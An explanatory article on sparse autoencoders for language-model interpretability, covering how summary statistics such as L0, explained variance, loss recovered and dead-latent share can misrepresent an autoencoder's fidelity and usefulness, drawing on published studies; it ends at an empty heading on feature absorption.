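# What summary statistics for sparse autoencoders do and do not reveal about usefulness

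## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which numbers are reported about it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside a language model and rebuilds it using only a few of its many units. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. Since 2023, SAEs have been a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers usually describe an SAE with some or all of five numbers: how many units are active at a time, how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, how well the language model still predicts text with the rebuilt vector in place, how many units are never active, and how well another language model can describe the units.

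### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, often with thousands of entries. Most current language models are transformers, which are built from layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately using hidden units called neurons. The values computed at all these steps for a particular token are the model's activations.

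Reading activations one neuron at a time can fail because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that set the pattern for much later SAE work, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

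The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this view, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but when *n* is large it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular, and the network gives each feature one of these. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. If each feature is absent from most inputs, few are present at once and the interference stays small. In one toy experiment, the researchers trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in directions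 that were not all perpendicular. The term "feature" proved hard to define, and the paper works with three candidate definitions.

Several papers challenged the hypothesis in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence. It estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though this figure depends on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *Returning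 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The dispute is unresolved, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the hypothesis were false. However, if people can read the neurons directly, without training anything, an SAE is worth training only if it does better than the neurons.

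### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE approximates an activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries, as a weighted sum of $M$ directions, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, $b$ is a constant offset, and the weight $f_i(x)$ is zero for nearly all $i$ on any given token. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its rule for when it fires and the direction it adds. The dictionary is the full set of directions, and its width is $M$.

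The encoder computes the weights and the decoder adds up the directions:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder computes each latent's score by taking the dot product of one row of $W_{enc}$ with the activation and adding a bias. The function $\sigma$ then sets low scores to zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions $d_i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

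To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a great deal of text, collect its activations (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors) and adjust the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$. Without a sparsity constraint, a wide SAE could copy its input by switching on many latents, and no latent would need to mean anything. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Neither term contains a label or a concept, so any meaning in the latents is a by-product of minimizing the two terms.

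The designer would like to penalise the number of active latents, but this count does not change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient training cannot use it. The L1 penalty is a substitute, but it has a side effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a single latent. If the true activation is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$. The SAE therefore reconstructs only half of the activation, although $f = 1$ would reconstruct it perfectly.

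Much of the work on SAE design since then has gone into better ways of enforcing sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero, leaves positive ones alone and relies on the L1 penalty for sparsity.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the *k* highest scores on each token and needs no penalty.
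- A BatchTopK SAE, the subject of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), shares one budget across a batch of tokens so that complex tokens can use more latents, and after training it switches to a fixed threshold, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.
- A JumpReLU SAE, the design of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, with a gradient approximation that lets training penalise the count of active latents directly.
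- A Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and penalises only the former.
- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes the most important latents to the front.

### The five summary statistics

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\#\{i : f_i(x) > 0\}\big]$$

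Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the mean and 1 for a perfect one. It can vary a lot within one family of SAEs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used the publicly released SAE with an L0 closest to 100 at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. On the study's prompts, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the fraction explained, ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22.

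The share of dead latents is the fraction of the dictionary that never fires on a large sample of text:

$$\text{dead share} = \frac{\#\{i : f_i(x) = 0 \text{ for every } x \text{ in the sample}\}}{M}$$

The sample used to count dead latents has no standard size. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported SAEs with no dead latents on every language model tested, but for many protein and vision models even the best settings left most latents dead.

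A small invented case shows the arithmetic for these three. Take activations with two entries and an SAE with four latents, whose directions are $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$, $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $d_4=(-1,0)$, with no offset. Three tokens pass through it:

| Token | Activation | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | $f_4$ | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
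| A | (6, 3) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | (5, 3) | 1 | 9 |
| B | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 10 |

Two latents fire on token A and one each on B and C, so L0 is (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.33. The mean activation is (3, 3). The squared errors sum to 2 and the squared distances from the mean sum to 20, so FVU is 2/20 = 0.10 and explained variance is 0.90. Latent 4 never fires, so the dead share is 1/4, or 25%. The dead share means little with only three tokens, because latent 4 might have fired on a fourth.

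Loss recovered requires the language model itself. The evaluator runs the model on text three times: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in place of the activation. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H_{SAE} - H_{orig}}{H_{zero} - H_{orig}}$$

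Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the residual stream, and 10.0 when zeros replace it. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.4/8.0, or 95%. This scale makes the SAE look good because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much.

The autointerp score is the mean, over a set of latents, of how accurately a language model can predict where each latent fires when all it has is a written description of that latent:

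$$\text{autointerp score} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \text{accuracy}_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of latents the evaluator scored, often a small part of the dictionary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a language model also writes the descriptions.

Fidelity should be reported alongside L0. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reports four of the five statistics for SAEs on a protein language model. Its SAE for layer 6 recovers 100.00% of the loss and explains 0.96 of the variance, but its L0 is 726.5, and the activation it reconstructs has only 320 entries. With more than two active latents per entry, good reconstruction is much less impressive. This is why papers on new SAE designs usually plot fidelity against L0 for a series of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues advise covering L0 values from 20 to 200.

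### Why the field relies on these numbers

Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against a list of the language model's true features, because nobody has one. Instead, they use quantities they can compute from the language model, the SAE and some unlabelled text, such as explained variance. Karvonen and colleagues call these quantities "unsupervised proxy metrics". They are also convenient, since L0 and reconstruction error come almost directly from the training loss.

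Bricken and colleagues, who set up the standard method, looked for a better measure. They first tried one from information theory, on the idea that the best dictionary would minimise the total information in the SAE and the data. It did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparsely they fired. They instead used a combination of manual inspection of latents, how often latents fired, reconstruction error and toy models, and wrote that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory".

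One way to get a list of true features is to use synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The benchmark can therefore match each latent to its closest feature and measure how often the latent fires when that feature is present and when it is absent. How well these results apply to a real model depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

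### What the users of one release see

Gemma Scope 2 is a public collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's open Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025), which announced the collection, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. It presents the collection as a resource for safety work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and sycophancy.

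A user who wants to download an SAE chooses mainly by layer, width and L0. On the download page for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google offers widths from about 16,000 to a million latents and three bands of L0: small (10–20), medium (30–60) and large (60–150). It recommends the medium band for most tasks and a width of 64,000 or 256,000. It refers users to the website Neuronpedia, where they can browse the latents to get a sense of what they are like.

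The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), reports L0, FVU, autointerp scores and the distribution of how often latents fire. Instead of loss recovered, it reports the increase in the language model's loss when the SAE is inserted, without dividing it by the increase caused by zeroing the activations, as loss recovered does. The text does not give the share of dead latents. Wider SAEs and higher L0 improved fidelity but had no significant effect on autointerp scores. SAEs on the residual stream raised the model's loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs did, although FVU, the other fidelity measure, was roughly the same at all three sites.

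McDougall and colleagues caution that there is "no consensus" on what makes a metric of SAE quality reliable. Their evaluations do not measure performance on jailbreaks, hallucinations or the other safety problems in the announcement. They list comparing SAEs with simple baselines on practical tasks as an open problem they hope others will take up. A safety researcher choosing an SAE from this release therefore has to infer its usefulness from statistics about sparsity, reconstruction and description.

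### Three things "good" can mean

That inference treats three different claims as one. One is that the SAE is faithful, meaning that its reconstructions can replace the activations at a reasonable L0. Explained variance and loss recovered measure this directly.

Another claim is that the latents are the model's real features, meaning the variables it computes with. Faithful reconstruction does not guarantee this. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation, which would make it a lookup table with no structure. A good description of a latent does not guarantee it either. Bricken and colleagues noted that latents could in theory reflect patterns in the text that have no bearing on what the network does, so they tested the latents' effects separately.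 Readable latents can also have known faults, such as feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases a general one should cover.

For someone with a specific task, the most important claim is that the SAE does it better than the alternatives. The other two claims are neither necessary nor sufficient for this one. A latent that only roughly matches anything in the model may still detect spam adequately, and a dictionary of real features may do worse than a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a faithful SAE also has real features or is useful.

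Those experiments use probes, ablation and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to separate positive from negative film reviews. A *k*-sparse probe is limited to *k* latents of an SAE, so its accuracy depends on whether the SAE has concentrated the concept in a few latents. Ablation means setting a latent or an activation to zero to see what changes. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output. Bricken and colleagues used ablation and steering on a latent that fires on Arabic script. When they ablated it, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced text consistent with their interpretation of the latent.

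A baseline is another method applied to the same task, and whether a method looks useful can depend on which baseline it is compared with. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons, selected without any labelled examples, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore a reasonable choice for someone with no labels, but someone with a few thousand labelled examples should probably train a classifier. An SAE proposed for the same task needs to be compared both with methods that require no labels and with trained classifiers.

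## What can a high reconstruction score hide?

### Loss recovered and the wrecked baseline

An SAE on the residual stream can score above 90% on loss recovered and still make the language model's predictions substantially worse. The score compares the SAE's reconstruction with setting the activations to zero, which deletes everything the earlier layers computed, including which token was at each position. The later layers then receive the same input whatever the text, so almost any reconstruction does better.

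In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the residual stream zeroed and 2.3 with the SAE's reconstruction in place. Loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/10.0, or 97%. But the 0.3 rise in loss means that the model's probability for the actual next token has dropped by about a quarter (in the geometric mean, since $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$). A much worse SAE that raised the loss to 3.0 would cut that probability by 63% and still score 90%. Changing the baseline can shift the score by just as much. If the baseline loss were 5.0 instead of 12.0, the better SAE would also score 90%.

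Gao and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 and proposed a different scale, the pretraining compute needed to reach the same loss. This requires a series of language models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.3, the SAE in the example keeps 10% of the original model's compute. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on loss recovered when inserted into GPT-4, but only 10% on the compute scale. Both figures are dated, since they describe a 2024 SAE on a 2023 model, but the gap between them comes from the scales and would appear for a newer SAE too.

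The compute scale has not replaced the older one, and 2026 papers such as *Aligned Training* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still measure loss recovered against zeroed activations. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind Gated SAEs, explained on LessWrong that the team used zeroing mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. Evaluators could substitute the mean activation instead, but they would have to specify where to calculate the mean. Conmy considered the compute scale a useful supplement, though a demanding one, because it requires facts about smaller language models. A simple remedy is to publish the raw losses, as the Gated SAE team did in a revised version of its paper, so that readers can choose their own baseline.

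### Explained variance and the largest direction

Explained variance can be high even when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs most directions in the activations poorly. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in many language models one direction accounts for nearly all the variation.

Massive activations can confound SAE evaluation. They are enormous values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers write them, and they produce attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from other positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines their effect on SAE evaluation. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the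 variance.

Their argument needs only Pythagoras. Split each reconstruction error into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and do the same for each activation's distance from the mean. The squared lengths add up in both cases. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{content}$$

where "content" is their name for everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly: error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total. The first term is therefore close to zero, which leaves

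$$\text{FVU}_{content} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{total}}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for a fraction $w_1$ = 0.99888 of the variance, leaving 0.00112 for all other components. The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.00037, which would usually be reported as 99.96% of variance explained. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so the SAEs leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, a fraction about 890 times the total FVU.

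PC1's effect on the reconstruction score matters more because PC1 seems to carry very little of the model's information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text-classification tasks, including film-review sentiment and news topics. On Qwen, the probes averaged 86.2% accuracy with the full activation, 86.3% without PC1, and 38.7% with PC1 alone. Qwen does need PC1 to work, since holding it at its mean value raised the model's loss from 2.6 to 8.4. But in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing PC1 with its average for each token position barely raised the loss, so in those models it behaves much like a signal that is fixed for each position.

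| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs in this table have the highest explained variance and the two Gemma sets have the lowest, but outside PC1, Qwen ranks last and the Gemma sets rank second and third. Comparing explained variance across language models is therefore nearly meaningless without also measuring $w_1$.

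These are small SAEs, with four latents for each entry of the activation and only 5 million tokens of training data. A bigger one would probably leave less than 33%. Among publicly released SAEs, the size of the problem depends mostly on preprocessing. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the reported error for Gemma Scope 2, the collection described above, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. OpenAI normalises each token's activation before encoding it, and the ratio for one of its GPT-2 SAEs is 10.9 when measured on the raw activations. For Qwen Scope, the ratio is 98.8 on unfiltered text, but its developers had discarded activations of extreme size during training, and with a similar filter the ratio fell to about 1.03. Someone choosing a released SAE should check how the developer normalised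 and filtered the data before interpreting the explained variance.

### Important latents that do not come back

The same component also distorts the search for an SAE's most important latents, which is commonly done by ablating each latent in turn and measuring how much the language model's loss rises. One would expect the latents with the largest effects to be the most firmly grounded in the model, and so to reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random initialization.

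Delisle and Tan found the opposite, that the most important latents were less likely than random ones to have a match in another run. They counted two latents from different runs as matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Qwen and three Pythia models gave similar results, with 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 unmatched.

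For example, suppose that the massive activation is the vector (6, 0, 0). One SAE reconstructs it with two latents, whose directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at strength 5. Another uses (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), also at strength 5. Both reconstructions are perfect and use two latents, so the SAEs tie on L0 and explained variance. Yet each latent in one SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each latent in the other. Ablating one latent in the first SAE leaves either (3, −4, 0) or (3, 4, 0), which halves the large component and adds an error of 4 in the second component. The model's loss jumps and the latent looks important, although the choice of this pair over the other was arbitrary.

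Consistent with this account, removing only the parts outside PC1 from the top 50 latents in four of the affected models reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss. The sparsity rule also matters, because TopK limits only the number of active latents, while an L1 penalty grows with their total strength. In this example, that total is 10 for the two tilted latents and 6 for a single latent pointing along PC1. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The older ReLU SAEs, which already include the penalty, scored 95% or more on every model.

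Delisle and Tan's main proposed fix is to subtract PC1 from the activation before it enters the SAE and add PC1 back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, it also cut reconstruction error outside PC1 by 33.9% and the increase in loss from inserting the SAE by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1. For an existing SAE, leaving latents that noticeably align with PC1 out of the ranking gives most of the gain in reproducibility without retraining.

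The gains were smaller in the other models, where the error outside PC1 fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. The two Gemma models were near the bottom of that range. Their top latents were already reproducible, at 87% and 92%, and the repair raised these figures only to 93.5% and 94.5%. In GPT-2, much of the problem occurs at the first token, and just excluding that position from the ranking raised the share of top latents matched across runs from 5.5% to 70%. The repair left the dictionary as a whole about as unstable as before, with 44% to 68% of latents matched across runs.

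The repair had mixed effects on practical tasks. The researchers tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents chosen from the top 50. On Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with ordinary SAEs but worked 37.5% of the time with repaired ones. On Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64% of the time with either. The performance of classifiers built on 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model, including Qwen, where the repair reduced error outside PC1 by a third.

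Reproducibility can lag behind reconstruction for reasons other than PC1. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracked SAEs on a small transformer trained on an arithmetic task. Reconstruction loss stopped improving within 20 passes through the training data (epochs), but the similarity between dictionaries from different runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise found that reconstruction can appear to have converged while similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. A developer who stops training when the reconstruction curve flattens may stop far too early for anyone who wants to study individual latents.

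### Is the leftover error harmless?

Suppose an evaluator excludes the first principal component (PC1) so that it doesn't inflate the score, and finds that a sparse autoencoder explains 80% of the remaining variance. This could be a good result if the missing 20% is noise that doesn't affect the language model's output. But a single total doesn't show whether the error falls on noise or on information the model uses.

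*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while each preserves a quantity that the other distorts. In the proof's simplest case, the activations have two entries, and each reconstruction puts all of its error into a different one. Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term meant to preserve whatever a linear probe could read from the activations. These SAEs had practically the same reconstruction error as ordinary ones, but the average distortion in what probes could recover was 10.6% to 11.4% lower, although some readouts got worse. The reconstruction score therefore doesn't capture some of what probes lose on reconstructed activations.

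When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to show how error falls as SAEs get larger, the fit was much better if they allowed for a floor that no amount of growth removes. They suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the error could be predicted from the activation itself, using released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. It would have predicted none if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. The size of the error was more predictable, with 80% to 95% of its variance explained in most layers.

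Shrinkage cannot fully explain the error. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but shrinkage alone would make the error a scaled-down copy of the activation, and the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues divided SAE reconstruction error into a part that a linear map can predict and a "nonlinear" part that it cannot. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the linear part shrank as SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more careful search cut the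 total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. This suggests that only some of the error consists of features a wider SAE would learn, and that this share can differ between two SAEs with the same FVU.

A theoretical result gives one reason why the error might have a floor. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers variation spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions and a TopK code that may use only *K* of them. The code captures a share of this variation that is at most on the order of $K \log k / k$. With 64 active latents and 4,096 directions that is about 0.13, and it goes to zero as the number of directions grows. Such a code needs few active latents to represent a concept that has its own direction, but variation spread over many directions mostly ends up in the error. Nobody has shown that the nonlinear error in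 real models is of this kind, but if it were, making the dictionary wider at the same L0 would not help.

Both parts of the error raise the language model's loss. When Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee made the stronger claim that SAE errors are "pathological". Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random points did, as measured by KL divergence, which compares all of the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. If this held up, SAE errors would lie in the directions where the model is most sensitive.

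Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced Gurnee's result but objected to the comparison with uniformly random directions. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a step in a uniformly random direction mostly follows directions in which they vary little, and it has little effect. When they instead took steps along the difference between two random activations with realistic statistics, the gap between SAE errors and the random baseline largely closed. The two had nearly the same effect in layer 6, though the match varied considerably between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the objection, since it also found GPT-2 more sensitive to changes in the direction of genuine activations than to changes in random directions.

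The new baseline may not be entirely fair either. In GPT-2, a realistic difference between activations could lie largely along the first principal component, where SAEs make almost no error. A better comparison would use random changes distributed across directions in the same way as the SAE's error. For now, the evidence suggests that SAE errors disturb the model about as much as realistic changes of the same size, and a good deal more than featureless noise, so they are probably not uniquely damaging.

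### What the scores do establish

A poor score is still a warning. If inserting the reconstruction sharply raises the language model's loss, the SAE has dropped something the model was using, and an explanation built from its latents will be incomplete. Low explained variance alone is weaker evidence of this. Lee and Heimersheim note that "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, generally have a high squared error but a low KL divergence. It is therefore useful to read the two kinds of score together.

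Comparisons between two SAEs are more reliable when both reconstruct the same layer of the same model, on the same text and with the same preprocessing, because the zeroed loss and PC1's share of the variance are then identical for both. Loss recovered will rank the two correctly by how much they increase the model's loss, although it makes the difference look small. In the invented example at the start of this section, halving that increase from 0.3 to 0.15 would raise loss recovered only from 97% to 98.5%.

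A large gain in reconstruction at equal L0 is evidence of better fidelity, but it doesn't show that an SAE's latents are more interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ReLU SAEs, which they gave 50% more latents to offset the extra compute needed to train the Gated design. In typical settings, the Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. In a small double-blind study, however, raters found latents from the two designs similarly interpretable, and the study could not determine whether either was better. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, and warn that small gains on it don't necessarily bring better representations. Even a large gain doesn't show how many of the model's true features an SAE has found, because an SAE can have high explained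 variance while finding few of them.

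## What do L0 and dead latents tell us?

L0 and the share of dead latents both describe how often an SAE's latents fire. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, and the dead share is the fraction of latents whose frequency is zero. Neither number depends on which tokens a latent fires on, so both can improve while the latents get worse at picking out a concept.

### L0 is an average frequency

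If latent $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the average number of active latents on a token is the sum of these fractions:

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = M\,\bar{p}$$

An SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 has a mean firing frequency of 0.5%. Every latent might fire on 0.5% of tokens, or 40 latents might fire on every token while the other 15,960 fire on 0.25% each, which also gives an L0 of about 80 (40 + 39.9). In the second case, half of the latents active on a typical token are the same 40 regardless of the text, so they provide little information about what distinguishes that token from any other.

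Training does little to prevent latents from firing on most tokens. In 2025 research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that the sparsity penalty in their JumpReLU SAEs depends only on the mean firing frequency across latents. Much the same is true of TopK SAEs. A latent that fires on most tokens can survive if it reduces the reconstruction error and other latents fire less to compensate. Both designs do produce such latents, and many of them look uninterpretable.

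The team's remedy was to add a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

$$\text{penalty} \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

The squared term dominates for latents that fire more often than $p_0$. With $p_0$ at 10%, the sum is 84 for the SAE whose latents all fire equally often and about 481 for the one with 40 permanently active latents, although their L0 is nearly the same.

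Smith and colleagues tested this on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most high-frequency latents and barely changed the rest of the histogram. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU SAEs, though the new SAEs still compared well with TopK and Gated ones. A plot of reconstruction against L0 would therefore show this drawback but not the benefit, which is in the spread of frequencies. In these SAEs, latents that fired more often tended to have lower autointerp scores, so the benefit appeared in those scores only when the team weighted them by frequency.

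The team was unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement overall, and had not tested these SAEs on steering or probing. The penalty might have split each high-frequency latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret. Some of the latents it removed might also have been meaningful.

### Are dense latents defects?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense latents are meaningful. They called a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. In their main experiment, they took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense latents reappeared. If dense latents were only a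 by-product of training, they should have reappeared in both cases.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the model represents such a quantity at every token, the pair will add about one to L0.

Sun and colleagues worked out what some of these latents do:

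- Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text.
- Some in early layers respond to nouns, verbs and other content words.
- In layer 25, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- One pair in the same layer follows how uncertain the model is about the next token, and ablating it changes that uncertainty.
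- Another pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction that can inflate explained variance.

This accounts for less than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also caution that, because dense latents fire together so often, an SAE could span the right subspace with directions that don't match the model's own variables. The retraining experiment is good evidence that the dense subspace belongs to the language model, but weaker evidence about any single latent in it. A penalty on all frequent latents probably suppresses some real signals along with the noise, and L0 does not distinguish the two.

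### Feature absorption

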